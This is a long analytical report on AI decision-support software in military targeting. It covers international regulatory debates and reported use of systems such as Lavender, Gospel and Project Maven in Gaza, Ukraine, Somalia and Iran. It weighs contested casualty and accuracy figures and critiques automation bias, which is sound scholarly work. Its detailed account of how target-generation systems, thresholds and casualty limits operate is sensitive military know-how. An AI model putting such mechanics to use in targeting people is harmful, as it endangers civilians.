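A better result would probably have changed little for decision-support software, because a protocol based on paragraph 25 would have excluded it. The mandate states adopted contains little agreed content, so a delegation could try to raise such software during the next two years, but any other delegation could keep it out of the text.

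### Who wants wider rules

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Lex International, which names both countries, along with India and Israel, as key opponents of negotiations. These governments object to new binding rules even for weapons that attack without human intervention. They would be unlikely to accept such rules for software that leaves the decision to a person, though their recorded objections concern the weapons, not the software.

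Türkiye set out its objections in detail just before the group adopted its report. It was willing to join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, that "must" referred only to duties a state already had, and that human judgement and control were not new legal standards. It opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It also said nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. This last condition would seriously hinder rules on decision support, because outsiders who cannot see the training data will struggle to find out what a classifier is likely to miss.

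The ICRC wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those designed to attack people. It treats decision support as a related but separate problem. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC has warned that decision-support systems may undermine the situation-specific judgements the law of war requires. It also argues that legal reviews should cover these systems if they are built into weapons or influence how forces use them. That would bring much of the software under an existing duty without changing the definition of an autonomous weapon.

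Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) treats the September text as a sufficient basis for negotiations, although the group thinks the text doesn't reflect all the progress made. Campaigners had a tactical reason to leave the scope alone, because reopening it would have given opponents another reason for delay. The campaign's language is sometimes broader than its legal aim. After the conference, the director of Stop Killer Robots spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle", a description that covers a good deal of software outside paragraph 25.

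### Joint or separate rules

Blanchard and Bruun wrote their June 2025 comparison of autonomous weapons and AI that recommends targets for SIPRI, to help governments decide whether to regulate the two together. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for it.

They find that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems have much in common. Both change what people do in targeting, and both can require someone to settle general questions, such as what a legitimate target looks like, long before an attack. Systems of either kind that use AI share its weaknesses: opaque models, poor data, enemy tampering and failure in unfamiliar conditions. The same rules of international humanitarian law apply to both, and lawyers have to work out how far a person may rely on a machine to meet a legal duty. After a wrongful strike, investigators may struggle to explain the machine's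 output or to assign responsibility among the many people who designed, bought and used it.

Unlike an error in an autonomous weapon, an error in a decision-support system leads to harm only through a person who acts on it. Governments have concentrated on limiting where, when and against what autonomous weapons can operate, and on letting people stop them. For decision-support systems, the useful safeguards help users challenge, correct or ignore an output.

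Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful, and the risk is that circumstances change after launch. With decision support, the user makes that judgement after seeing the software's output, which may distort it. Blanchard and Bruun think the debate on autonomous weapons has paid too little attention to this distortion. They also point to the surveillance and data collection behind decision support, which raise human rights questions that the Geneva talks have hardly explored.

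A decision-support system can become what has been called a "de facto" autonomous weapon if its recommendations arrive quickly and the operator passively approves them. Whether this happens depends less on the software than on how cluttered and changeable the battlefield is, whether the system connects directly to a weapon, and who may authorise what.

They set out three policies that governments could follow:

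- *Add decision support to the autonomous weapons talks.* Negotiators could use a decade of expertise on human control. But they would have to choose between covering only the few systems closest to weapons and widening the agenda until the discussion became shallow.
- *Create a dedicated process*, perhaps as a working group inside an existing forum. It could deal with data, surveillance and the early stages of targeting. It would also need time, money and new research, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons where the two overlap.
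- *Have no specific policy* and rely on general principles for military AI. This is flexible, but the principles would probably be too general to reduce the particular risks of decision support.

The paper concludes that the evidence could justify any of these options and that the choice will depend on political will. But its first recommendation is that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, so it leans slightly towards separate rules. It says any such process should draw on the work already done on weapons.

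The paper's weakest reason for keeping decision support separate from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons is that the talks are neutral about technology and so might overlook problems specific to AI. But a duty to let users question an output is useful whatever produced the output. In the depot case, the collateral damage tool calculated correctly from an outdated building record, and a simple rule-based program would have made the same mistake. The breadth of decision support is a better reason, because software that forecasts demand for spare parts does not belong in a weapons treaty. Since November 2026, after the paper was written, there has also been a practical reason. The countries at the Geneva talks cannot agree to use the word "negotiate" about autonomous weapons, so the talks are a poor place to start on a larger and less familiar subject.

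### Forums that cover military AI more widely

Several other initiatives already include decision support, at least in general terms. None of them binds anyone.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, on 24 December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It also asks the Secretary-General to gather states' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. That request put decision-support software on the UN's agenda, and the ICRC and several researchers addressed it in their submissions. The resolution sets no standard for how armies should test or use such software.

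The Assembly took up the subject again in 2025. In June 2026, states met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI, where they could compare positions without negotiating a text. Such meetings are a reasonable place to work out what rules on decision support might contain, and they could develop into the dedicated process that Blanchard and Bruun suggest, but they create no obligations.

The Netherlands and South Korea initiated the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action, which names decision-support systems in combat operations among the high-impact uses of military AI. It calls for appropriate human involvement, including human judgement and control over the use of force. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. At the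 third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China did.

The United States launched the most specific of these texts, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. It defines military AI to include "not only weapons but also decision support systems". States that endorse it agree to define each system's uses clearly, test it within those uses throughout its life, and let the relevant defence staff audit its data sources and methods. They also agree to train users well enough to reduce automation bias, and to have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, whether or not those uses involve weapons. These commitments closely resemble what Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons, but they also cover the software that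 the directive leaves out.

More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* notes that Germany has endorsed both the declaration and REAIM while also supporting a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, so governments need not choose between the two routes. Nobody checks whether the endorsers keep their promises, and a government can abandon its promises without formally withdrawing.

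### Britain and the European Union

Britain has gone further than the United States in turning its general principles into procedures. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published the first part of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an internal rulebook. This part is a directive, so staff must follow it. It applies to AI across defence, from robotic weapons to office software, so it covers a tool that ranks targets whether or not the tool counts as a weapon.

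The policy puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and manage them as the system develops. The Pentagon's five principles are similar but don't assign that job to anyone. In the depot case, a British team would have had to consider how bias or gaps in the data could cause harm, and a senior officer would have been responsible for that assessment.

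JSP 936 would not necessarily have prevented the strike. A risk assessment covers only the questions the team thinks to ask, and a team could overlook something like the missing feed from the health ministry. The Ministry of Defence also monitors its own compliance, and a later government can rewrite the policy without a vote in Parliament. Still, the policy shows that a military can write one set of rules for weapons and advisory software without first defining the boundary between them.

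The European Union's AI Act is binding and carries fines, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that public international law is more suitable for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's separate treaty on AI also excludes national defence.

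Article 14 of the Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. Because of the exclusion, that duty protects job applicants whom an employer's software ranks, but not people whom an army's software ranks as possible targets. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September 2026 talks that compared the EU Act with South Korea's AI law and had "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its title, so campaigners have noticed the gap.

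The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same image classifier to an army and a border police force, the Act covers the police use, and the company may have to document its data and test the classifier's accuracy for that customer. The army might benefit from this work, but the Act doesn't require it to ask for the results, and tests on border crossings would reveal little about how well the classifier recognises trucks in a war.

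## Reported use in Gaza and Ukraine

Israel's war in Gaza has produced the most detailed public evidence of how soldiers use targeting software under pressure. The war began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. Most of the evidence comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the Israeli army disputes much of it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

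### Three Israeli systems

**Gospel**, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other objects to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* brought it to wide attention in November 2023. +972, an Israeli-Palestinian news site sharply critical of the war, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Gospel uses hundreds of predictive algorithms to search intercepted messages, social networks and satellite images. One looks for small changes in farmland that might indicate a buried rocket launcher. A former military leader said this compressed a week's work into 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer then adds it to the "target bank", the army's stock of researched targets.

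Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that Gospel produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

**Lavender** rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, according to Abraham (2024). The article, *‘Lavender’*, was published in April 2024 and draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. The software learns from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looks for the same traits in the rest of the population. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, and so can frequent changes of phone or address. Commanders choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

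Where's Daddy tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home. It does not assess who is a militant. The officers told Abraham that the army preferred to strike people at home because its surveillance could most easily find them there.

The systems are more connected than these descriptions suggest. According to the Post, Lavender's scores fed into Gospel, which analysts could query for all kinds of targets.

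### The reported figures

Four numbers from the Lavender investigation appear in nearly every later discussion of it. They measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Who supplied it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people | People Lavender marked as suspected militants, at its peak | Four of Abraham's six sources | No such kill list existed |
| 90 percent accuracy | Share of a sample of marked people whose link to Hamas intelligence staff confirmed | Abraham's sources, describing an internal check | Analysts must verify every target |
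| 20 seconds | Time one officer spent on each marked person, mainly to confirm that the person was male | The officer himself, "B." | Analysts must make an independent examination |
| 15 or 20 civilians | Expected deaths that officers could accept when attacking a junior militant | Two of Abraham's sources, who gave different numbers | Officers assess each strike individually |

Lavender marked 37,000 people, and how many of them were killed is unknown. The total rose and fell with the threshold for marking someone. It is larger than the roughly 30,000 members that Israel attributed to Hamas in 2023, according to +972 Magazine, though Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad.

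Intelligence staff calculated the 90 percent accuracy figure by checking several hundred randomly chosen people whom Lavender had marked. Because of that result, the sources said, the army let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence, starting about two weeks into the war. But the check could not show how many militants Lavender had missed. It tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police, and one source called the boundary of affiliation vague. It apparently did not test who was carrying the phone on the night of a strike. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

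The 10 percent error rate may not apply to all 37,000 people Lavender marked, so the number wrongly marked may not be 3,700. Staff drew the sample at one threshold, and commanders later changed the threshold. The error rate also depends on the share of real targets in the population.

B. gave 20 seconds as his own practice, and a separate check on expected civilian deaths came afterward. The Post's sources said that vetting a suggestion from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Both accounts could be accurate, since they come from different people and may describe different units or steps.

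The casualty limit has the strongest support of the four. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk five, and the limit rarely reached ten. For a few senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 expected civilian deaths. One of Abraham's sources put the number at about 300 for Ayman Nofal, who led a Hamas brigade.

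These limits changed over time. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and then rose. Kingsley found that, from 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry.

Abraham's sources disagree about how long the campaign against junior militants lasted. One, "E.", said that the army stopped bombing them in large numbers after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. Others said that the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and that the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands of people a few weeks later, as ground troops moved in. If E. is right, the mass strikes on junior militants were ending just as the approval came. The officers may have worked in different places or misremembered the dates. Either way, the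 interviews are much better evidence that the practice existed than of how many strikes it produced.

### The Israeli army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published their fullest reply, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. According to the document (IDF, 2024), an analyst examines a suggestion and the sources behind it, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the only basis for identifying a target. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The document does not mention Where's Daddy.

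In an earlier statement, published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army went further and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

That denial is the hardest part of the army's account to accept. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it estimates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. The head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence corps, had also described such a tool in a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, which Israeli media reported at the time. He explained how it compared people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. He apparently did not name Lavender, so the army could argue that he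 meant another tool, but its statement denied using any such system.

Calling Lavender a database contradicts the journalists less than it seems to. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley about databases, including one code-named Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. A database can hold a score next to each name, and some units could have used this one as a list of confirmed militants even if nobody designed it that way.

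The army's two descriptions of Gospel may differ for a similar reason. In November 2023 its spokesperson promoted the system as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace". In the later document, the army denies that Gospel generates targets on its own. The spokesperson probably used "target" to include the system's suggestions, while the document uses it only for what an analyst has approved.

Most of the officers describe how they verified targets in practice, while the army cites its rules. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some would confirm a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The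 Post's sources said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. They said poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked with none.

A rule requiring independent checks very likely existed, and some units very likely ignored it. But the accounts conflict over what the senior ranks approved. Abraham's sources say the army gave sweeping approval for adopting Lavender's lists, while the army says its regulations never allowed this. If there was a written order behind that approval, it has not become public.

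The accounts of proportionality are also partly compatible, because an officer could apply a ceiling of 20 expected deaths and still weigh each strike below it, as the army says its officers must. But "A.", who worked in a target operations room, said that the principle of proportionality did not exist in practice. The army acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its methods had remained lawful.

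The Israeli army argues that its tools make intelligence more precise and reduce errors. Its public account gives no error rate, score threshold or average review time that would let outsiders check this claim. Human Rights Watch (2024), by contrast, found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Model errors, thresholds and casualty limits

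Reports on Lavender often run together three causes of civilian deaths, which would need different remedies.

The model itself made mistakes. Abraham's sources said it flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. Some of these errors came from the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry among its examples of operatives, which led the software to treat a civilian pattern of communication as suspicious. Better data and testing might have reduced such errors.

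Commanders chose Lavender's thresholds. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. Lowering the threshold requires no change to the software, but it flags people who resemble known militants less closely. B. said the system then started to flag civil defence staff and police officers. If Lavender had been part of a weapon under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a change like this might have triggered new tests. Abraham's sources mention no new sample check after commanders lowered the threshold.

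The lists for the tracking system Where's Daddy involved a similar choice, sometimes made at a surprisingly low level of command. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Strikes that stay within casualty limits can kill many civilians even if the software identifies every target correctly. A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If an army carried out 100 strikes on houses like that, killing everyone inside, and Lavender was right about 90 of the men, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 other people. Of those, 900 would die in the houses where Lavender was right and 110 in the ten where it was wrong. If all 100 men were militants, the strikes would still kill 1,000 civilians. These numbers are invented and do not estimate the toll in Gaza, but they illustrate that a more accurate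 model can prevent few civilian deaths once commanders accept ten for each junior fighter.

Two Israeli attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, isolate the effect of the army's rules fairly well. In 2014 the army phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof before attacking his home, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 it attacked him at his siblings' home without warning. According to his brother, the bomb killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family. Israel had known who he was for years, so a mistaken Lavender score can hardly explain those deaths.

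Applying the limits also required an estimate of how many people were in a building. This came from a different, flawed model, which seventeen soldiers and officials described to Kingsley. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared current phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate what share of residents remained. Officers then multiplied a building's pre-war population by that share. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents seemed to remain, a house that had held 16 people would count as holding about three.

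In November 2023 the army struck a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Relatives had since moved in, and two survivors said that 52 people were inside. Because the neighbourhood was largely empty, the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful. A limit of 20 offers little protection if the estimate is 3 and the true number is 52. The survivors counted at least 42 dead. The army said that it had been aiming at a tunnel.

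One of +972's sources claimed in 2023 that the army knew exactly how many civilians each strike would kill, but a source in the 2024 investigation said the model was "not connected to reality". The later account is more convincing because Kingsley's much larger group of witnesses described the same flaws, and American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about them.

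Delays caused further errors that the scores and limits did not address. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the building with two other families inside. The sources said the army had also dropped its usual check after strikes on junior militants, so it often did not learn whether the target was dead or how many civilians had died with him. Without that information, it could not have found out how accurate either model was in use.

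### How much depended on AI

Some of the officers defended the software. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The army told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army who thinks Western militaries must adopt AI, called it a game-changer for pace but not for quality.

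Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the pace of the bombing was itself the harm. According to a newspaper account cited in the essay, the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army had attacked 15,000. In Daniel's view, Lavender and Gospel removed a shortage of targets that had limited the bombing, and examining strikes one at a time misses the combined effect of thousands.

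Good evidence supports part of this argument. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its pre-war target bank within days, and it is hard to see how analysts working by hand could have produced tens of thousands of names to replace it. The campaign against junior militants probably could not have taken the form it did without software.

By the Israeli army's own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. According to +972's sources, the army attacks these largely for the effect on civilian morale. Choosing a high-rise to bomb requires little AI. Netanyahu reportedly told the chief of staff that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, so a shortage of approved targets might not have restrained the army for long.

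The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gaza's Health Ministry had counted more than 73,000 dead by August 2026. Israeli military officials had disputed the ministry's figures during the fighting but reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 in January 2026. The ministry does not separate civilians from combatants, and its total cannot be used to identify which strikes began with a machine's recommendation.

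In 2025, +972 Magazine reported two findings about the data behind the systems. The first was that the Israeli army had stored millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its cloud services. The second came from a classified army database, which indicated that only one in four of some 6,000 detainees from Gaza were militants. This suggests that the army often struggled to tell militants from civilians even when it had them in custody, but it is not an error rate for Lavender, since soldiers may detain people on much weaker suspicion than they need for an attack.

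In September 2026, netzpolitik.org's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* presented an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The army maintains in its October update that its use of the tools is lawful.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's targeting software mostly looks for equipment and positions. The main system, Delta, is a shared digital map that combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from observers. The defence ministry extended it to all levels of the armed forces in 2025. A tool called Avengers searches video for Russian vehicles, and the ministry has said it detects about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week.

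Ukrainian artillery crews use Kropyva, a tablet app, to calculate their fire. Another tool, GIS Arta, proposes a unit to attack each reported target and has been compared to ride-hailing apps. Ukraine also uses software from Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Reuters in February 2023 that the company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. In early 2026 Ukraine and Palantir launched the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers can train AI on battlefield data, initially to help intercept attack drones.

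The public record for Ukraine establishes that these systems exist and roughly what they do, but it is thinner than the record for Gaza on how well they perform. The figures come mainly from the ministry and the companies, and they rarely include the systems' errors.

Near the front line, most vehicles and dug-in positions belong to one army or the other, and many civilians have left. An operator can check a reported tank on video. A drone is often still overhead when the shell lands, so its crew can see what the shell hit. If the tank turns out to be a wreck or a decoy, the army has usually wasted only a shell.

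A photograph of a man entering his house doesn't show whether he belongs to Hamas, and roughly half the population would pass B.'s test of whether the target was male. The people around him are mostly his family, and an error can kill everyone in the building, whereas a similar error by a Ukrainian battery would waste some ammunition.

The contrast has limits, because civilians still live in towns close to the Ukrainian front and in occupied cities behind it, where a van may be carrying soldiers or civilian supplies. Drones are also increasingly used against individual soldiers, and recognising a uniform is not enough to establish that an attack is lawful, because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

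## Reported use by the United States, from Somalia to Iran

American targeting software, like Ukraine's, began by detecting vehicles and other objects. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply computer vision to drone video, because drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. The first software drew boxes around objects and labelled them. Analysts still had to work out what the people in the video were doing and whether to report it.

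### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Google, the project's first technology partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir replaced it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The military had already introduced the software in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017.

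Much of what outsiders know about this period comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by Katrina Manson. According to the book, the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent.

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection was correct but did not establish who was inside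 the vehicle, and a more accurate detector would have given the commander the same information.

Palantir's main contribution was the Maven Smart System, which put the project's many feeds on a single display. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked out how to use it in a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco's 2024 CSET study of the corps, reports an estimate that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The corps had set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In February 2024 one of its targeting officers told Bloomberg that he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes.

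Those figures measure output, not how many of the targets were correct. Published accuracy figures are much less impressive. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

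A single accuracy figure does not separate missed targets from false alarms. That is a serious omission, because the military may bomb a lorry that the software labels as a tank. The data also predate the Iran war by about two years or more, so they are a poor guide to how well Maven performed there.

On 2 February 2024 US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that algorithms had helped narrow down the targets. Moore said a person checked the result of every step involving AI. The command had also tried software that recommended weapons and plans of attack, but Moore said it frequently fell short.

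Two years later such recommendations were in use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven had identified the friendly unit best positioned to strike each target in Iran. It also generated courses of action, including attack vectors and munitions, the Arms Control Association reports. The Pentagon says people still made the decisions. The software, which had helped them watch video in 2017, was by 2026 also drafting the plans they approved.

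### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, where US forces had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab for over a decade. Colin Carroll, the project's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

Shabibi's investigation compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. The Intercept published it in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the figures, which cover alleged US strikes in the two years on either side of December 2017. The last row below is calculated from the first two.

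| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 deaths.

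Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not establish that Maven increased the harm, as Shabibi acknowledges. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

Several other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officials lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Dropping the near-certainty requirement would probably increase both the number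 of strikes and the deaths per strike, with or without AI. It also makes the "before" period a poor baseline, because that period includes about eight months under the looser rules.

In later years, the number of strikes rose when the rules were loosened and fell when they were tightened, while the use of Maven only grew. According to Common Dreams, US forces carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 but only 51 in President Biden's four years in office. After Trump returned and lifted restrictions again, they carried out 124 in 2025 and another 68 by 23 June 2026, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. It is not publicly known how much US forces in Somalia relied on Maven in each of those years, so these figures don't rule out that it contributed to the increase. Maven is meant to find more targets faster, and it may well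 have made a larger campaign easier to run once the rules allowed one. The change in rules is still the better explanation for most of the extra strikes.

The rise in deaths per strike is harder to explain and may not reflect a real change. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so the difference between that rate and one in five could easily be chance.

The counts are uncertain. An analysis published by Hiiraan Online argues that Airwars uses broad criteria and attributes some strikes by other forces to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* acknowledges that attribution has become increasingly difficult and that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The same page gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only declared or likely US actions. The two periods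 in the new comparison alone add up to at least 104, so the comparison presumably also includes strikes for which US responsibility is less certain.

The official count is far lower and much less believable. US Africa Command maintained in 2020 that more than a decade of strikes and raids had caused two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). A Pentagon investigation found that the military had followed its standard procedures in that attack, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). The Intercept (2019) describes an Amnesty International report on five other strikes that killed 14 people. Amnesty found substantial evidence that the United States was responsible for four of them, but Africa Command rejected all of Amnesty's findings.

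Palantir said in response to the 2026 investigation that Maven's technology is "critical" to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The quoted statement includes no figures. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

### The opening of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. It reports that they struck 13,000 targets within a month, about 430 a day.

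*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from displaying a known target on a map to proposing a new one. Planners must have prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, since the usual process for planned air strikes takes 72 hours. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, and some of the intelligence on file was several years old.

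Central Command also used Anthropic's Claude. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal listed its tasks as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours before the bombing, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses. Olson writes that the model was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. Defense One mentions reports that Pentagon leaders had also used Claude to plan the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

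Accounts differ on what Claude contributed to target selection. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Part of the disagreement is probably about words, as it was with Israel's Gospel. If an officer asks a language model for every missile battery in a database, ranked by importance, the model "suggests" targets that analysts found years ago. The figure of 1,000 therefore does not mean that Claude found 1,000 new targets, though Claude could still have influenced which known targets the military bombed first.

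Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders mistook speed and scale for military victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

### The school in Minab

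At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, and other counts range from 150 to 180. The school stood on land that was once part of a neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

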